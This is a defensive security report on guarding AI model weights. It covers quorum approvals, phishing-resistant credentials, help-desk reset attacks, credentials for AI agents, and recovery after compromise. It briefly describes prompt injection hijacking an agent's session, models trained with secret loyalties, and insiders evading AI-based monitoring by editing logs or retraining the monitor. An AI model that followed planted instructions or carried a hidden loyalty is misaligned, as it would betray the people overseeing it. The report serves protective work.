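At least one of the two people required for any operation on weights would have to be a custodian, the highest of five staff tiers. The company would interview custodians and their references, rescreen custodians every 13 months, monitor them closely and restrict the work they can take after leaving. Only custodians could enter the secure areas unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

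A plain threshold scheme does not enforce the custodian rule, because any k shares are enough to recover the key. Shamir suggests giving senior people more shares, so that a president with three could sign a cheque alone. But extra shares let a custodian act with fewer colleagues, and three junior people could still act without a custodian. To enforce the draft's rule, a company would need to split the key into two necessary parts, one given only to custodians and the other only to other staff.

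The draft justifies dual authorization partly on the grounds that companies can't investigate staff as governments do. That is a sensible reason for the rule, but limited vetting also weakens the rule, because both approvers pass through the same vetting. A state that can get one agent through may be able to get a second through, especially if it has years to try. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5 without government help.

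### Approvers who cannot see what they approve

A thief with one stolen credential may be able to get past dual authorization by persuading an honest colleague of its owner to approve his request. Suppose any of the five administrators can request the weights, any other can approve, and approvers approve one fraudulent request in ten. The thief has a 9.6% chance of stealing at least one of the five credentials in a year, so his chance of success is about 1%, more than twice the 0.38% chance that he steals two. This estimate depends on how often approvers refuse requests, which Anthropic does not report.

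Careful approvers can fail too. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released funds only after several of its staff had signed with separate hardware devices. The staff prepared and reviewed transfers on a web page run by an outside supplier, Safe. The thieves had taken over the computer of a Safe developer and used it to change the page's code. When Bybit's staff went to make a routine transfer, the page displayed the transfer they expected but sent their devices an instruction to replace the program controlling the wallet. After the required number of people had signed, the thieves emptied the wallet.

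All the signers relied on the same page, so the thieves could deceive everyone by compromising it, without stealing any signer's key. The compromise was much like the shared event in the calculation above. More signers using that page would not have helped, and neither would threshold signatures, since the staff would have jointly signed the wrong instruction. Their hardware devices received the real instruction, but in a technical form that few people can read.

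The example company could make the same mistake if its approvers see only a description such as "copy version 12 to the test cluster". The approval should apply to the exact command, including the destination and the hash of the file, and any change should void it. At least one approver should read the command on a machine that doesn't depend on the software that displayed it to Ruth. The control plane can also refuse any destination outside a short list, whoever approves it.

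These measures work for copying, where an approver can check the destination, but they are much weaker for changes to the model. An approver can confirm that a file is the one colleagues tested, but can't tell from its billions of numbers whether somebody has trained in a hidden behaviour. Automated review can help with volume. Anthropic says it uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine code changes, mainly in less sensitive files. Claude's review is not independent, however, if Claude also wrote the change.

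### Collusion

In Shamir's cheque example, a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. Recruiting them is risky, because anyone he approaches may report him. If each colleague has a 10% chance of agreeing and otherwise goes to the security team, he has a 10% chance of recruiting one accomplice and a 1% chance of recruiting two. Requiring a second accomplice gives less protection if he can pick old friends or people he knows to be unhappy, as a real conspirator would.

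NIST suggests rotating approval duty to make collusion harder, and the SL5 draft reproduces that advice. If the control plane assigns each of Ruth's requests at random to one of her four colleagues, an accomplice among them will get about one in four. Ruth could submit a harmless-looking request, withdraw it if it goes to anyone else, and try again the next day. Rotation therefore works only if somebody also watches for withdrawn and repeated requests.

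The root key's operator chose a better safeguard by drawing its officers from separate organisations. They have different employers, so one manager can't pressure all of them, and one round of layoffs can't give them all the same grievance. AI companies may hesitate to give outsiders any control over model weights, their most valuable asset, but an outsider who holds a single share of an encryption key learns nothing about the weights and can't decrypt them alone.

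### Emergencies that cannot wait

NIST also warns organisations to consider the risks of dual authorization when safety requires an immediate response. At night, if each administrator has an even chance of answering within ten minutes, the chance of failing to assemble a quorum in that time is as follows:

| People needed to stop the machines | Chance of failing |
|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 3% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 19% |
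| Any 2 of 5, including one of two custodians | 31% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 50% |

No company should accept a 31% chance of being unable to stop a misbehaving model, so one person should be able to stop the machines. Restarting them with changed settings, copying the weights or deleting backups should require several people. Nobody can recover deleted backups, so deleting them should wait for a quorum even if the person asking says it is urgent.

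Some urgent actions, such as restoring a model from backup after an attack, are riskier than a stop. The company can gather approvals for these in advance, as the root key's operator does with its signatures, or keep an emergency account for them. An attacker who knows that an outage lets one person skip the quorum has a reason to cause one. Any emergency route should therefore alert every holder as soon as someone uses it.

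### When the custodians are the danger

So far this report has described custodians protecting the system from others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the people who control the most capable AI systems could themselves use them to seize power. They point out that in the past, anyone who wanted to take over a country needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do the work of those soldiers and officials, a small group no longer needs their consent.

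They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty, which the model might pass on to successors it helps build. Or a few people could keep capabilities such as superior planning, weapons design or hacking to themselves. On this view, reducing the number of people with access protects the weights from thieves but also removes colleagues who might object.

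The argument depends on AI systems that can replace large numbers of skilled people. Some developers think such systems may be close, though this is open to doubt. In its safety roadmap, updated in May 2026, Anthropic calls it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could automate or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers in fields that include weapons development. It adds that fast progress in those fields could upset the global balance of power.

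A more practical reply is that wider access is also dangerous. If twenty people can each copy the weights, a foreign state or a criminal group is more likely to get them, and may put them to worse use than the custodians would. This is a good argument, but it applies only to letting more people act alone, because requiring more people to act together makes both theft and abuse harder. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want strong information security, partly because an intruder could plant a secret loyalty too.

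But a quorum protects against the custodians only if some of its members are willing to refuse. Five people who report to the same chief executive may all follow his orders, and he can replace any who object. The obvious remedy is to give some of the shares to outsiders. If the company and the outsiders split five shares, one side must hold at least three, so a three-of-five rule lets that side act alone. If each side holds three of six shares and four are needed, neither can act without the other. On the figures used above, that rule has a 0.22% risk of lockout. It also gives each side a veto, and Shamir warned that vetoes can paralyse a group with conflicting interests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count heads of state among the people who might attempt a coup, so a government agency may not be a safe outside holder.

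Even a well-chosen quorum covers only the actions that need its approval. Custodians who want to misuse a model may not need to copy or change it, because they can give it instructions through an internal interface. Preventing that requires records of how insiders use the model, and somebody independent to read them. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. If the custodians can edit those records or retrain the model that searches them, they can hide what they do. Changing the monitoring should therefore also require a quorum, including at least one person whom the company's leaders can't dismiss.

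## Managing each person's credentials from issue to withdrawal

Even a three-person quorum depends on how well each person protects their credential. In the earlier arithmetic, p, the yearly chance that a thief gets a given holder's credential, was 2%. A company can lower that chance by issuing credentials carefully, restricting the kinds it allows, and withdrawing them quickly when someone changes jobs or leaves.

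### How often breaches begin with a stolen credential

The best-known count of how breaches begin is in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Verizon collects anonymised cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. In a sample of 19,905 breaches, intruders first got in by abusing credentials in 13% of cases and by exploiting software flaws in 31%. Phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks someone into giving an attacker what he needs, accounted for 16%. Pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to win the victim's help, often by phone, accounted for 6%.

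The previous year's figure for credential abuse was 22%, according to Passwork, which sells password software. The drop to 13% overstates the improvement because Verizon now counts pretexting separately, as TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* notes. The 13% also counts credential abuse only when it is the first step of a breach, while Passwork reports that it appears at some stage in 39% of the breaches.

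None of these figures gives a value for p. Verizon counts breaches but not the administrators whose credentials stayed safe. Its sample also excludes breaches in which employees misused their own access, and the published summary has no separate figures for AI developers.

### Issuing the first key

When the example company hires Ruth, it has to confirm that she is who she claims to be and that she receives the key herself. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognise fraud, hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. He turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI. KnowBe4 caught him when his new work laptop began loading malicious software.

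For the few people who can copy or change a model, the company should check identity documents in person and hand over the key at the same meeting. This also prevents someone else from registering the first key on a new account. NIST requires a person adding a key to sign in with an equally strong credential, but only if the account already has one. If Ruth's account starts with just a password, anyone who learns it can register the first key. NIST also requires the service to notify the account's owner by a separate route whenever someone adds a credential, so Ruth would at least find out.

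Ruth should leave the meeting with two keys and keep the second somewhere safe. If she has a 5% chance of losing each key in a year and the losses are independent, her chance of losing both is 0.25%. Across five administrators, a second key for each reduces the expected number of emergency replacements from one every four years to one every 80. The benefit disappears if she carries both on one keyring, because she would then lose them together.

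### Why a security key works where a texted code fails

A thief sets up a copy of the company's sign-in page and sends Ruth a link. She types her password, and the thief's software enters it on the real page. The service texts her a six-digit code, which she also types into the fake page. The software passes it on within seconds, and the thief now has a session in Ruth's name.

Guessing the code would have been much harder. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* caps consecutive failed attempts at 100, so a thief has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code. The code is weak because it works for whoever types it, and codes from a phone app have the same flaw. A thief can also receive texted codes directly by persuading the phone company to move Ruth's number to his SIM card. NIST classes codes sent over the telephone network as "restricted", so an organisation using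 them must accept a documented risk and offer an alternative.

A security key prevents the relay by tying each signature to a web address:

1. When Ruth registers the key at admin.example.com, it creates a secret for that address and gives the service a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them.
2. At sign-in, the service sends a random number, the challenge. Her browser passes it to the key along with the address of the page she is actually visiting.
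3. The key looks up its secret for that address and, once she touches it, signs data that includes the challenge and the address.
4. The service checks the signature, the challenge and the address.

If Ruth is on the thief's page at admin-example.com, the key has no secret for that address. The thief can forward a genuine challenge, but he can't get a signature for the genuine site. Ruth doesn't have to notice the hyphen, which fits NIST's definition of phishing resistance as protection that doesn't rely on the user's vigilance.

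| Credential | Can a fake page relay it? | Can a thief copy it remotely? | Acceptable at NIST's highest level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | yes | yes | only together with a cryptographic key |
| Code by text message | yes | yes, by taking over the number | no |
| Code from a phone app | yes | yes, if he copies the app's secret | no |
| Passkey synced between devices | no | yes, if he takes over the syncing account | no |
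| Hardware security key | no | no, unless the device has a flaw | yes, with a PIN, password or fingerprint |

Google and researchers from New York University and the University of California, San Diego tested several of these methods in a study published in 2019, using more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Texted codes stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of attacks aimed at particular people. Google found no successful targeted phishing among users who relied only on security keys. However, the study was observational, Google sells security keys, and people who choose them are probably more careful than others. Tools that relay codes automatically have become easier to get since then, so the figures for texted codes may now be too high.

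In 2022, attackers sent similar text messages to employees of Twilio and Cloudflare, two American internet companies, with links to fake sign-in pages. Twilio employees entered their passwords, and the attackers got in and reached some customers' data. Three Cloudflare employees made the same mistake, but the company required hardware keys, so the attackers could not sign in. Two companies are too few to measure the effect of hardware keys, and these two also differed in other ways.

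### What NIST requires at its highest level

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) defines three levels of assurance. The highest, AAL3, requires two factors. One must be a cryptographic key that resists phishing and can't leave the protected hardware that holds it. The other can be a password, a PIN, or a biometric such as a fingerprint. Passkeys that sync between devices don't qualify, because syncing exports the key. The person must also confirm each sign-in with an action, such as touching the device.

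NIST requires AAL3 sessions to end within 12 hours and recommends ending them after 15 minutes of inactivity. It recommends maximum sessions of 24 hours at AAL2 and 30 days at AAL1. If a thief copies a session token at a random moment, the token has on average half its lifetime left, or six hours at AAL3 and 15 days at AAL1. Six hours is far longer than a thief needs to copy the example company's weights over a fast connection.

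NIST prohibits services from making people change passwords on a schedule, but requires them to force a change if there is evidence of compromise. People who have to choose a new password often just change the old one in a small, predictable way. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested this on the password histories of more than 7,700 old university accounts. Given an account's earlier password, their method found the next one within five guesses for 17% of accounts. A monthly change therefore gives less protection than it seems to, though the students and staff in that sample may have been less careful than trained administrators.

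The ban applies to passwords that people choose. A machine credential is a long random string, so replacing it on a schedule limits how long a stolen copy works without making the next one easier to guess.

NIST also says that its levels protect against theft, but that few technical controls can stop a person from deliberately sharing a credential. This matters for administrators because Ruth can hand her key to a colleague and tell him the PIN.

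### Daily use on a separate computer

A security key protects the sign-in, but a thief who can run software on Ruth's laptop can wait until she signs in and then copy the session token. SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen credentials, says the same of second factors in general. The LastPass intruder also got past the second factor with a copied cookie.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a joint guide from the American agencies NSA and CISA and partners in four other countries, recommends privileged access workstations and multi-factor sign-in for administrative access to AI systems. A privileged access workstation is a computer that the administrator uses only for administration. It has no email or general web browsing and runs only approved programs. The control plane accepts administrative commands only from these workstations.

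Keeping two computers and moving information between them is inconvenient for Ruth. If she finds it too slow, she may start copying files across on a USB stick or ask for an exception. The arrangement is probably worth the trouble for the five people who can change the model, but few companies could impose it on every researcher who reads a training log.

If administrators share an account, the company has to change everyone's credential to remove one person. Sharing also hides who acted and lets one user shut out the rest. Each administrator should therefore have a named account. The root account is an unavoidable exception with some cloud providers, so the company should lock its credentials away and record who takes them out.

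### Stores for secrets and modules for keys

Administrators also need credentials that belong to no single person, such as the password to a database or the token that lets one program call another. People tend to leave these in chat messages, source code and settings files. A service called a secret store keeps them encrypted, releases each one only to a named person or program, and logs the release. Many stores can also create a temporary credential on request and revoke it an hour later, so there is no permanent credential to copy. RAND recommends such a store for API keys.

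A store holds many secrets, so whoever controls it gets them all. At LastPass, access to one engineer's vault was enough to read the whole backup. The example company should keep its storage keys and decryption keys in separate stores with different administrators.

A secret store hands over the secret, whereas a hardware security module, like those that guard the internet's root key, uses the secret internally and returns only the result. Suppose a company signs each new version of its model, and an intruder controls the signing server for two days. If the signing key is a file, he can copy it and sign altered models until the company revokes the key and every machine has received the revocation. If the key is in a module, he can request signatures only during those two days. The module's log should list what it signed, but the company still has to find and reject every signature he obtained.

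A module can also hold the key that decrypts the weights, but it can't protect the weights themselves while the model is running.

### Permission for the task and the hour

Suppose each of the five administrators needs to copy weights for about two hours a month. If the permission is permanent, a thief who gets into any of their accounts can use it at any time. If it is granted only for those two hours, each account has it for about 24 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 0.3% of the time.

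Temporary elevation gives a person a stronger role for a limited time. Ruth's ordinary account lets her read the system's status and stop the machines. To copy weights, she requests a stronger role, names the task and touches her key again. The control plane grants the role for two hours, then removes it. Anthropic and OpenAI both make access to weights expire, as described earlier.

The 0.3% is too optimistic, since a thief can watch Ruth's session and act as soon as she elevates her privileges. He can also request the role himself if that takes only a click in an open session. Requiring a fresh touch of the key stops him from doing that remotely, unless he can trick Ruth into touching it for his request. The most dangerous actions should require a second person's approval.

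The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit that publishes security standards, reports in *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) that 83% of incidents in which intruders gained further permissions involved no software flaw. The figure suggests that many intruders found accounts with more access than their owners needed, though it doesn't show how often temporary permissions would have stopped them.

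Stopping the machines should not depend on this arrangement, and the emergency account should work without the elevation service, in case that service fails while the model is misbehaving.

### A new role, then a departure

After two years, Ruth moves to the team that tests new models. Her new manager asks for the permissions she needs, but nobody asks to remove the old ones, because her former colleagues still call her when something breaks. After a few such moves, an employee may have more access than anyone intended.

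RAND recommends tying permissions to roles instead of individuals. When someone changes role, their old permissions end, and a manager who wants that person to keep one has to ask for it. A regular review should catch these exceptions if the reviewer knows what each permission does, but a manager given a list of 300 permissions and an "approve all" button will probably approve them all without checking them.

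Withdrawing a departing employee's credentials is the most urgent step, because a former employee knows the system and may be angry. Sudhish Ramesh resigned from the network equipment maker Cisco in April 2018. Five months later he accessed its cloud systems without permission and deleted 456 virtual machines that ran its video-meeting service. More than 16,000 customer accounts stopped working for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded over $1 million to customers. An American court sentenced Ramesh to two years in prison.

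Cancelling Ruth's key stops new sign-ins but may leave her open sessions running for up to 12 hours. It also leaves in place the machine credentials she created, any shared password she remembers and any recovery phone in her name. The company should therefore record an owner for every credential from the day of issue. When Ruth leaves, it should disable her account, end her sessions and cancel her keys within the hour, then rotate every shared secret she could read. After a breach, a company may have to do the same for everyone at once.

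A company has less control over its contractors' staff than over its own. Verizon found that only 23% of suppliers with missing or badly secured multi-factor sign-in on their cloud accounts fixed the problem completely. Suppliers took almost eight months to resolve half of the findings of weak passwords and wrongly set permissions. Scans found these weaknesses, and Verizon does not report how many led to a breach. Even so, a company that relies on a supplier to report when its staff leave should set the supplier's credentials to expire automatically, perhaps every month.

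### The reset route is a credential too

Ruth's hardware key gives no protection if a stranger can phone the help desk, claim to be Ruth and have a new key registered. Everyone who can reset her access in effect holds her credential, so the company has to include the help desk when it counts who can copy the weights.

MGM Resorts, the American casino company, suffered this kind of attack in September 2023. According to press accounts, the attackers found an employee's details online and phoned the help desk in that person's name. MGM has not published a full account of how they got in. It shut down many of its systems, and guests had trouble with room keys and slot machines for days. The company estimated the cost at about $100 million. Less than two weeks before MGM announced the attack, the sign-in supplier Okta warned that callers were persuading its customers' help desks to reset all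 the second factors for their most powerful administrators.

The British retailer Marks & Spencer lost its online shop for about six weeks after a cyberattack in 2025, and expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by around £300 million. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had convincingly impersonated someone, using that person's details, and that their entry involved a third party. He did not give a full technical account, so the widely reported story that the attackers got a help desk to reset a password is plausible, but its details are unproven.

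A polite, well-prepared attacker can call a help desk many times. If each call has a 5% chance of success, ten calls to different staff give the attacker a 40% chance of at least one reset. Training might cut the chance per call to 2%, but the chance of at least one reset in ten calls would still be 18%. In the phishing simulations that Verizon examined, the median success rate by voice and text message was 40% higher than by email. That comparison rests on only 35 simulated voice and text campaigns, none of which measured how often a real help desk grants an attacker's request.

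NIST's rules for recovering an account are weaker than its rules for signing in. If the organisation checked a person's identity only to one of the two lower standards, an AAL3 account is no harder to recover than an AAL2 account. NIST requires a biometric comparison during recovery only for people who went through the strictest check, an on-site session that collects the biometric. NIST also requires the organisation to send a letter when someone recovers an AAL3 account, but an attacker may have finished days before it arrives.

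The example company should set a stricter rule for its five administrators. The help desk should have no technical means of resetting their credentials, however convincing the caller. To get a replacement, Ruth should have to appear in person before two colleagues who know her, or use the spare key from the safe. Recognising her voice on the phone or asking about her birthday or first school isn't enough. NIST forbids voice as a biometric and tells services not to use such questions. An administrator who loses both keys while travelling may be unable to work for a day or two, which is tolerable because the other four can take over.

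### Lending credentials to AI agents

Ruth now asks an AI agent to fix a fault in the cluster's settings. She starts it in a terminal on her workstation, where she has already signed in, so the agent can run any command she can. If her session allows her to copy the weights, the agent can copy them too, although the task needs only permission to edit one file.

The agent can also read anything in its workspace, including a token that someone left in a settings file. If an outside company runs the agent's model, the agent may send that company the token along with other text. An attacker can exploit the agent's access through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. The attacker doesn't need Ruth's key, because the agent is already using her session.

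Verizon found that 45% of employees now use AI regularly on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Of those using AI services, 67% do so through accounts their employer doesn't manage. Source code is the most common material they submit to outside models. The data come from companies that monitor what leaves their devices, and the published summary has no figure for how much of that code contained working credentials.

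Another problem is that the audit log records Ruth's name for every command, whether she typed it or the agent chose it. If a command deletes a backup, the company can't tell from the log whether to question Ruth or examine the agent's instructions. Ruth may not know either, because an agent that issues a command every five seconds issues 8,640 in a 12-hour session, and checking each one for 30 seconds would take her 72 hours.

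An agent should therefore have its own machine credential, linked to the person who started it. The control plane can issue a token that records that the agent is acting for Ruth on this task and allows only actions that the task requires and Ruth may perform. The token should expire when the task ends. If the task needs a secret, a separate program outside the workspace can add it to each approved request, so that the agent never sees it. The agent can still misuse the secret through that program, much as an intruder can misuse a hardware module, but it can't copy the secret or use it elsewhere.

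Some actions, such as deleting a backup or changing a permission, should still need Ruth's approval. The control plane can require a fresh touch of her hardware key before it carries them out, which software alone can't provide. This works only if such requests are rare. NIST no longer accepts sign-in methods in which a person simply approves a prompt on a phone, because attackers sent so many prompts that people approved one to make them stop. If an agent asked for 50 touches a day, Ruth would also start approving requests just to clear them.

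Official guidance on agent identity is recent and still general. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper seeking comments on how existing standards could identify agents, limit their permissions and link their actions to a person. The paper set no requirements. CISA, NSA and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom went further that spring in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, advising organisations to give each agent its own cryptographically verified identity, few permissions and short-lived credentials, and to require a human decision before high-impact actions.

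The advice is sound, but it multiplies the credentials a company has to manage. If each of the five administrators runs ten agents a day, and each agent gets its own token, the company issues more than 12,000 tokens in a working year. Nobody can track those by hand, so an automated service has to issue and cancel them. Anyone who controls that service can create an agent with any permissions, so the company should protect it as strictly as the root credential.

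## Regaining control after a compromise

Suppose the example company learns that a thief has been signing in as Daniel, one of the two administrators who also hold the root credential. The company has regained control once its administrators can act on the system, the thief can't, and the administrators have good reason to believe both. Restoring service is a separate goal. The model could be answering customers again within an hour while the thief still has access to the weights, and the company could have full control of a cluster that is switched off. Customers and managers will ask when the service is coming back, so the company should decide before any attack who has the authority to keep it off.

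For years NIST described incident response as a cycle of preparation, detection, containment, eradication, recovery and review. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, replaced that handbook in 2025 and treat incident response as part of an organisation's everyday management of risk. Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (2016), in *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery*, deal with recovery alone and give guidance on writing playbooks, testing them and improving the plan. For a stolen administrative credential, a playbook could follow this order:

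1. Set up a channel and computers that the thief can't read.
2. Contain the intrusion by cutting the thief's connections.
3. Find every way he could get back in.
4. Revoke and replace credentials, from the root downwards.
5. Rebuild whatever nobody can vouch for.
6. Verify that the thief is out.
7. Reconnect in stages.

A discovery at a late step can send the company back to an early one.

### A clean channel, then containment

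To regain control after a compromise, a company needs a few laptops and phones that have never depended on its own sign-in service, and a printed list of phone numbers to call. An intruder who can read an administrator's email can see the message telling all administrators to change their passwords at noon, and create a new account for himself at 11:55. If someone types a new password on an infected laptop, the intruder can capture that too, as the LastPass intruder did with an engineer's master password.

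Delaying action to watch an intruder is a bad choice when model weights are at risk, because at 10 gigabits per second he could send out a 1-terabyte copy more than a hundred times in a day. Investigators often want to wait because an intruder who knows he has been noticed may delete logs or switch to a foothold that nobody has found. A sensible middle course is to cut outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second at once, so that one copy takes nine days, and to disconnect the cluster completely as soon as the clean laptops are ready. The machines should stay on if possible, since a restart wipes their memory and any trace of the intruder's programs in it.

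### Why changing the password is not enough

Suppose the company takes the obvious step of disabling Daniel's account and changing his password at 10:00, and its session tokens last 60 minutes.

| Time | Event | Thief's access |
|---|---|---|
| 9:40 | The thief signs in as Daniel | Daniel's account |
| 9:50 | He uses the root credential to create a second account | both accounts |
| 9:59 | His session as Daniel receives a fresh token | both accounts |
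| 10:00 | The company disables Daniel's account and changes the password | both accounts |
| 11:00 | The last of Daniel's tokens has expired | the second account |

The token still works after the account is deleted because many services check only its signature and expiry time, not whether the account still exists. An hour is long enough to copy the weights four times. The company could make every service check the account with the sign-in service on each request, but then an outage of the sign-in service would stop everything immediately. Five-minute tokens are a reasonable middle course, although they need renewing 12 times as often.

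The second account doesn't expire, and neither does a new key on somebody else's account, a changed recovery phone number, a copied machine credential or a program the thief scheduled to run next week. If he left six such footholds and a search has an 80% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all six is only 26%. A second, independent search raises it to 78%, and a third to 95%. One missed foothold can undo the recovery, so it is often safer to build a fresh system and move over only what the company can account for.

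### From the root downwards

If the company cancels the second account while the thief still holds the root credential, he can create a third. One intruder on Google's cloud, described earlier, did much the same with service accounts. Replacing the root credential won't help if the thief can open the recovery mailbox, because he can use it to reset the new credential. The company should therefore first regain control of the mailbox and phone that can reset the root credential, then replace the root credential. Next, it should replace the keys the sign-in service uses to sign its statements and tokens, then the administrators' credentials, and finally the machine credentials.

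The last group may be the largest. If the company has 400 machine credentials and each takes ten minutes to replace by hand, replacing them all takes about 67 hours. A company that already replaces them automatically can run the same process ahead of schedule.

### Resetting the master key of Active Directory

Many companies keep their list of users and computers in Active Directory, Microsoft's sign-in software, which runs on servers called domain controllers. Someone who signs in receives a ticket that other services accept as proof of identity for up to ten hours by default. The controllers protect these tickets with a key derived from the password of an account called krbtgt, which no person uses. A thief who copies that key can forge tickets, known as golden tickets, for any user without signing in.

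The controllers remember the two most recent krbtgt passwords, so a single reset leaves the stolen key working. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025) therefore recommends two resets. If the thief has key A and the company makes the first reset at 10:00, the sequence looks like this:

| Time | Newest key | Previous key | Does stolen key A work? |
|---|---|---|---|
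| Before 10:00 | A | an older key | yes |
| After the first reset at 10:00 | B | A | yes |
| After the second reset, later than 20:00 | C | B | no |

Microsoft tells administrators to wait ten hours between the resets, or longer if they have extended ticket lifetimes. By then every legitimate ticket made with key A has expired, so the second reset interrupts nobody. The company must also confirm that key B has reached every controller, and Microsoft supplies a script that checks this.

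The thief can keep forging tickets during those ten hours. Two resets in quick succession would stop him sooner, but they would also cancel legitimate tickets and force the company to restart many services. FRSecure's *KRBTGT Password Reset Guide* advises against this in all circumstances, because it risks further damage and destroys evidence. That advice is too strict for a company whose weights are being stolen. But if the company has already disconnected the network, the thief can't use his forged tickets, so waiting ten hours does little harm.

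The reset also has to wait for the search for footholds, because a thief who still controls a domain controller could copy key C. Microsoft says its recovery team resets the key after making sure that all back doors are closed.

### Maersk and the one surviving copy

On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware struck Maersk, the Danish shipping company. Attackers had spread it through the update mechanism of M.E.Doc, an accounting program common in Ukraine. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that NotPetya crippled Maersk's network within seven minutes. Maersk kept control of its ships, but bookings and container terminal gates failed.

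Maersk's domain controllers backed one another up by holding copies of the same directory. This protects against the loss of some controllers, but NotPetya wiped all the connected ones at once. Maersk could restore other data from backups because the storage systems had survived, but the index to those backups was on an infected server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025) reports that the internet phones were also down.

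One of Maersk's controllers survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. Bekker (2018) gives the best-known version of the story, which places it in Ghana. Banks and Powell, who have both headed Maersk's security, place it in Lagos, Nigeria. Their agreement is some evidence for Lagos, but both were speaking years later from memory or hearsay. The Ghana account is not an official forensic report either, as BTW Media points out. According to Dark Reading, Powell said that staff removed the machine and flew it to Copenhagen. Maersk rebuilt its network from the copy it held.

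Restoring the directory took nine days, and Powell thought the target should be 24 hours. Maersk's chairman later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days. The attack cost Maersk between $250 million and $300 million.

Maersk was very lucky that one of its controllers was offline during the attack. If a company has 100 controllers and each is offline 0.1% of the time, the chance that at least one is offline at a given moment is under 10%. A backup on a disconnected drive in a safe gives the same protection at all times.

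### Deciding what to rebuild

The surviving controller was trustworthy because it had been disconnected since before the attack. Recovery is harder when a thief has been inside for months, because the backups may include his accounts. If the company keeps 30 daily backups and he arrived 45 days ago, all of them are suspect. Microsoft's *Recovering Your Active Directory Forest* tells administrators who don't know when a failure occurred to look for the backup with the last safe state, and strongly recommends daily health logs to help them date the failure. Keeping one offline copy a month for a year would also help.

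Restoring an old backup also restores old credentials. If a company restores its directory from a March backup, the passwords that people replaced in April work again, and so do the accounts of anyone who left in May. The company has to revoke these credentials again before it reconnects the restored system.

After a break-in, the company should reinstall any server that the attacker controlled, since he may have altered the tools that would check it. Model weights are easier to check, because an administrator can use a clean machine to compare them with hashes that the company recorded offline before the break-in. But a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded. If the attacker entered on day 20 of a training run and the company noticed on day 50, he could have altered the training data in between, and the hash of every later version would still match.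 The cautious choice is to return to the version saved on day 19 and repeat a month of training. That could cost millions of dollars on a large cluster, so before agreeing to it, managers will want strong evidence that the attacker reached the training data.

### Checking that the intruder has gone

Ruth can do some simple checks, such as trying the old passwords, keys and tokens to confirm that they fail, and matching every account to a person or program that needs it. She should do this from a clean computer, using logs that the thief could not have edited.

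A quiet period after the clean-up is weaker evidence that the thief is gone than it appears. Suppose there is a 30% chance that he still has access and, if he does, a 10% chance each day that the company notices him. After 30 quiet days, the chance that he still has access falls to about 2%. If he is patient and the daily chance of noticing him is 1%, the chance that he still has access falls only to 24%. Reconnecting in stages gives the company more evidence. It can open the system first to a few administrators, then to staff, and finally to customers, while keeping the limit on outgoing traffic.

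### Emergency accounts

The steps described so far require at least one rightful administrator who can sign in. An emergency account, often called a break-glass account, is for use when none can. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that an organisation without one may lose all administrative control and have to wait for Microsoft's support staff to restore it.

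Careful security can itself cause this kind of lockout. Suppose every administrator's powers are temporary, and each request for them needs approval from an administrator whose powers are active. If everyone's powers have lapsed, nobody can approve anyone. Microsoft lists this case among its reasons for having emergency accounts, and recommends that organisations:

- keep at least two, with permanent administrative powers and no link to any one person's phone;
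- use a phishing-resistant way of signing in that differs from the one administrators normally use;
- exempt them from rules that could block a sign-in during an emergency;
- store their credentials in separate fireproof safes;
- alert other administrators whenever anyone uses one, and review each use afterwards;
- test them at least every 90 days, and after changes of staff.

The example company's administrators already use hardware keys, so its emergency accounts might use smartcard certificates, which Microsoft also accepts. Otherwise, a flaw in the hardware keys could lock out the administrators and the emergency accounts at the same time.

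Frequent testing makes it much less likely that every emergency account is broken when one is needed. Suppose that once every two years, on average, something breaks an emergency account, such as a new sign-in rule that someone forgot to exempt it from, and nobody notices until the next test. Two such accounts would both be broken about 6% of the time with yearly tests, but only about 0.5% of the time with tests every 90 days.

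An emergency account is attractive to a thief because its exemptions leave it with fewer checks than Ruth's account. Its security depends on the safe and the alert. No single person should be able to open the safe, and the alert should go to several phones by a route that doesn't pass through the company's own email. If someone reads the alert within five minutes and cuts the connection, a thief who began copying the weights immediately will have less than half of them. An alert does little good if nobody knows who should answer it. At LastPass, alerts took 18 days to reach the right team.

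### Facebook's outage and out-of-band access

An emergency account is useless if its holder can't reach the system. Out-of-band access provides a separate route, such as a mobile-data link to the machines' management ports. In Facebook's October 2021 outage, its out-of-band access failed along with its main network.

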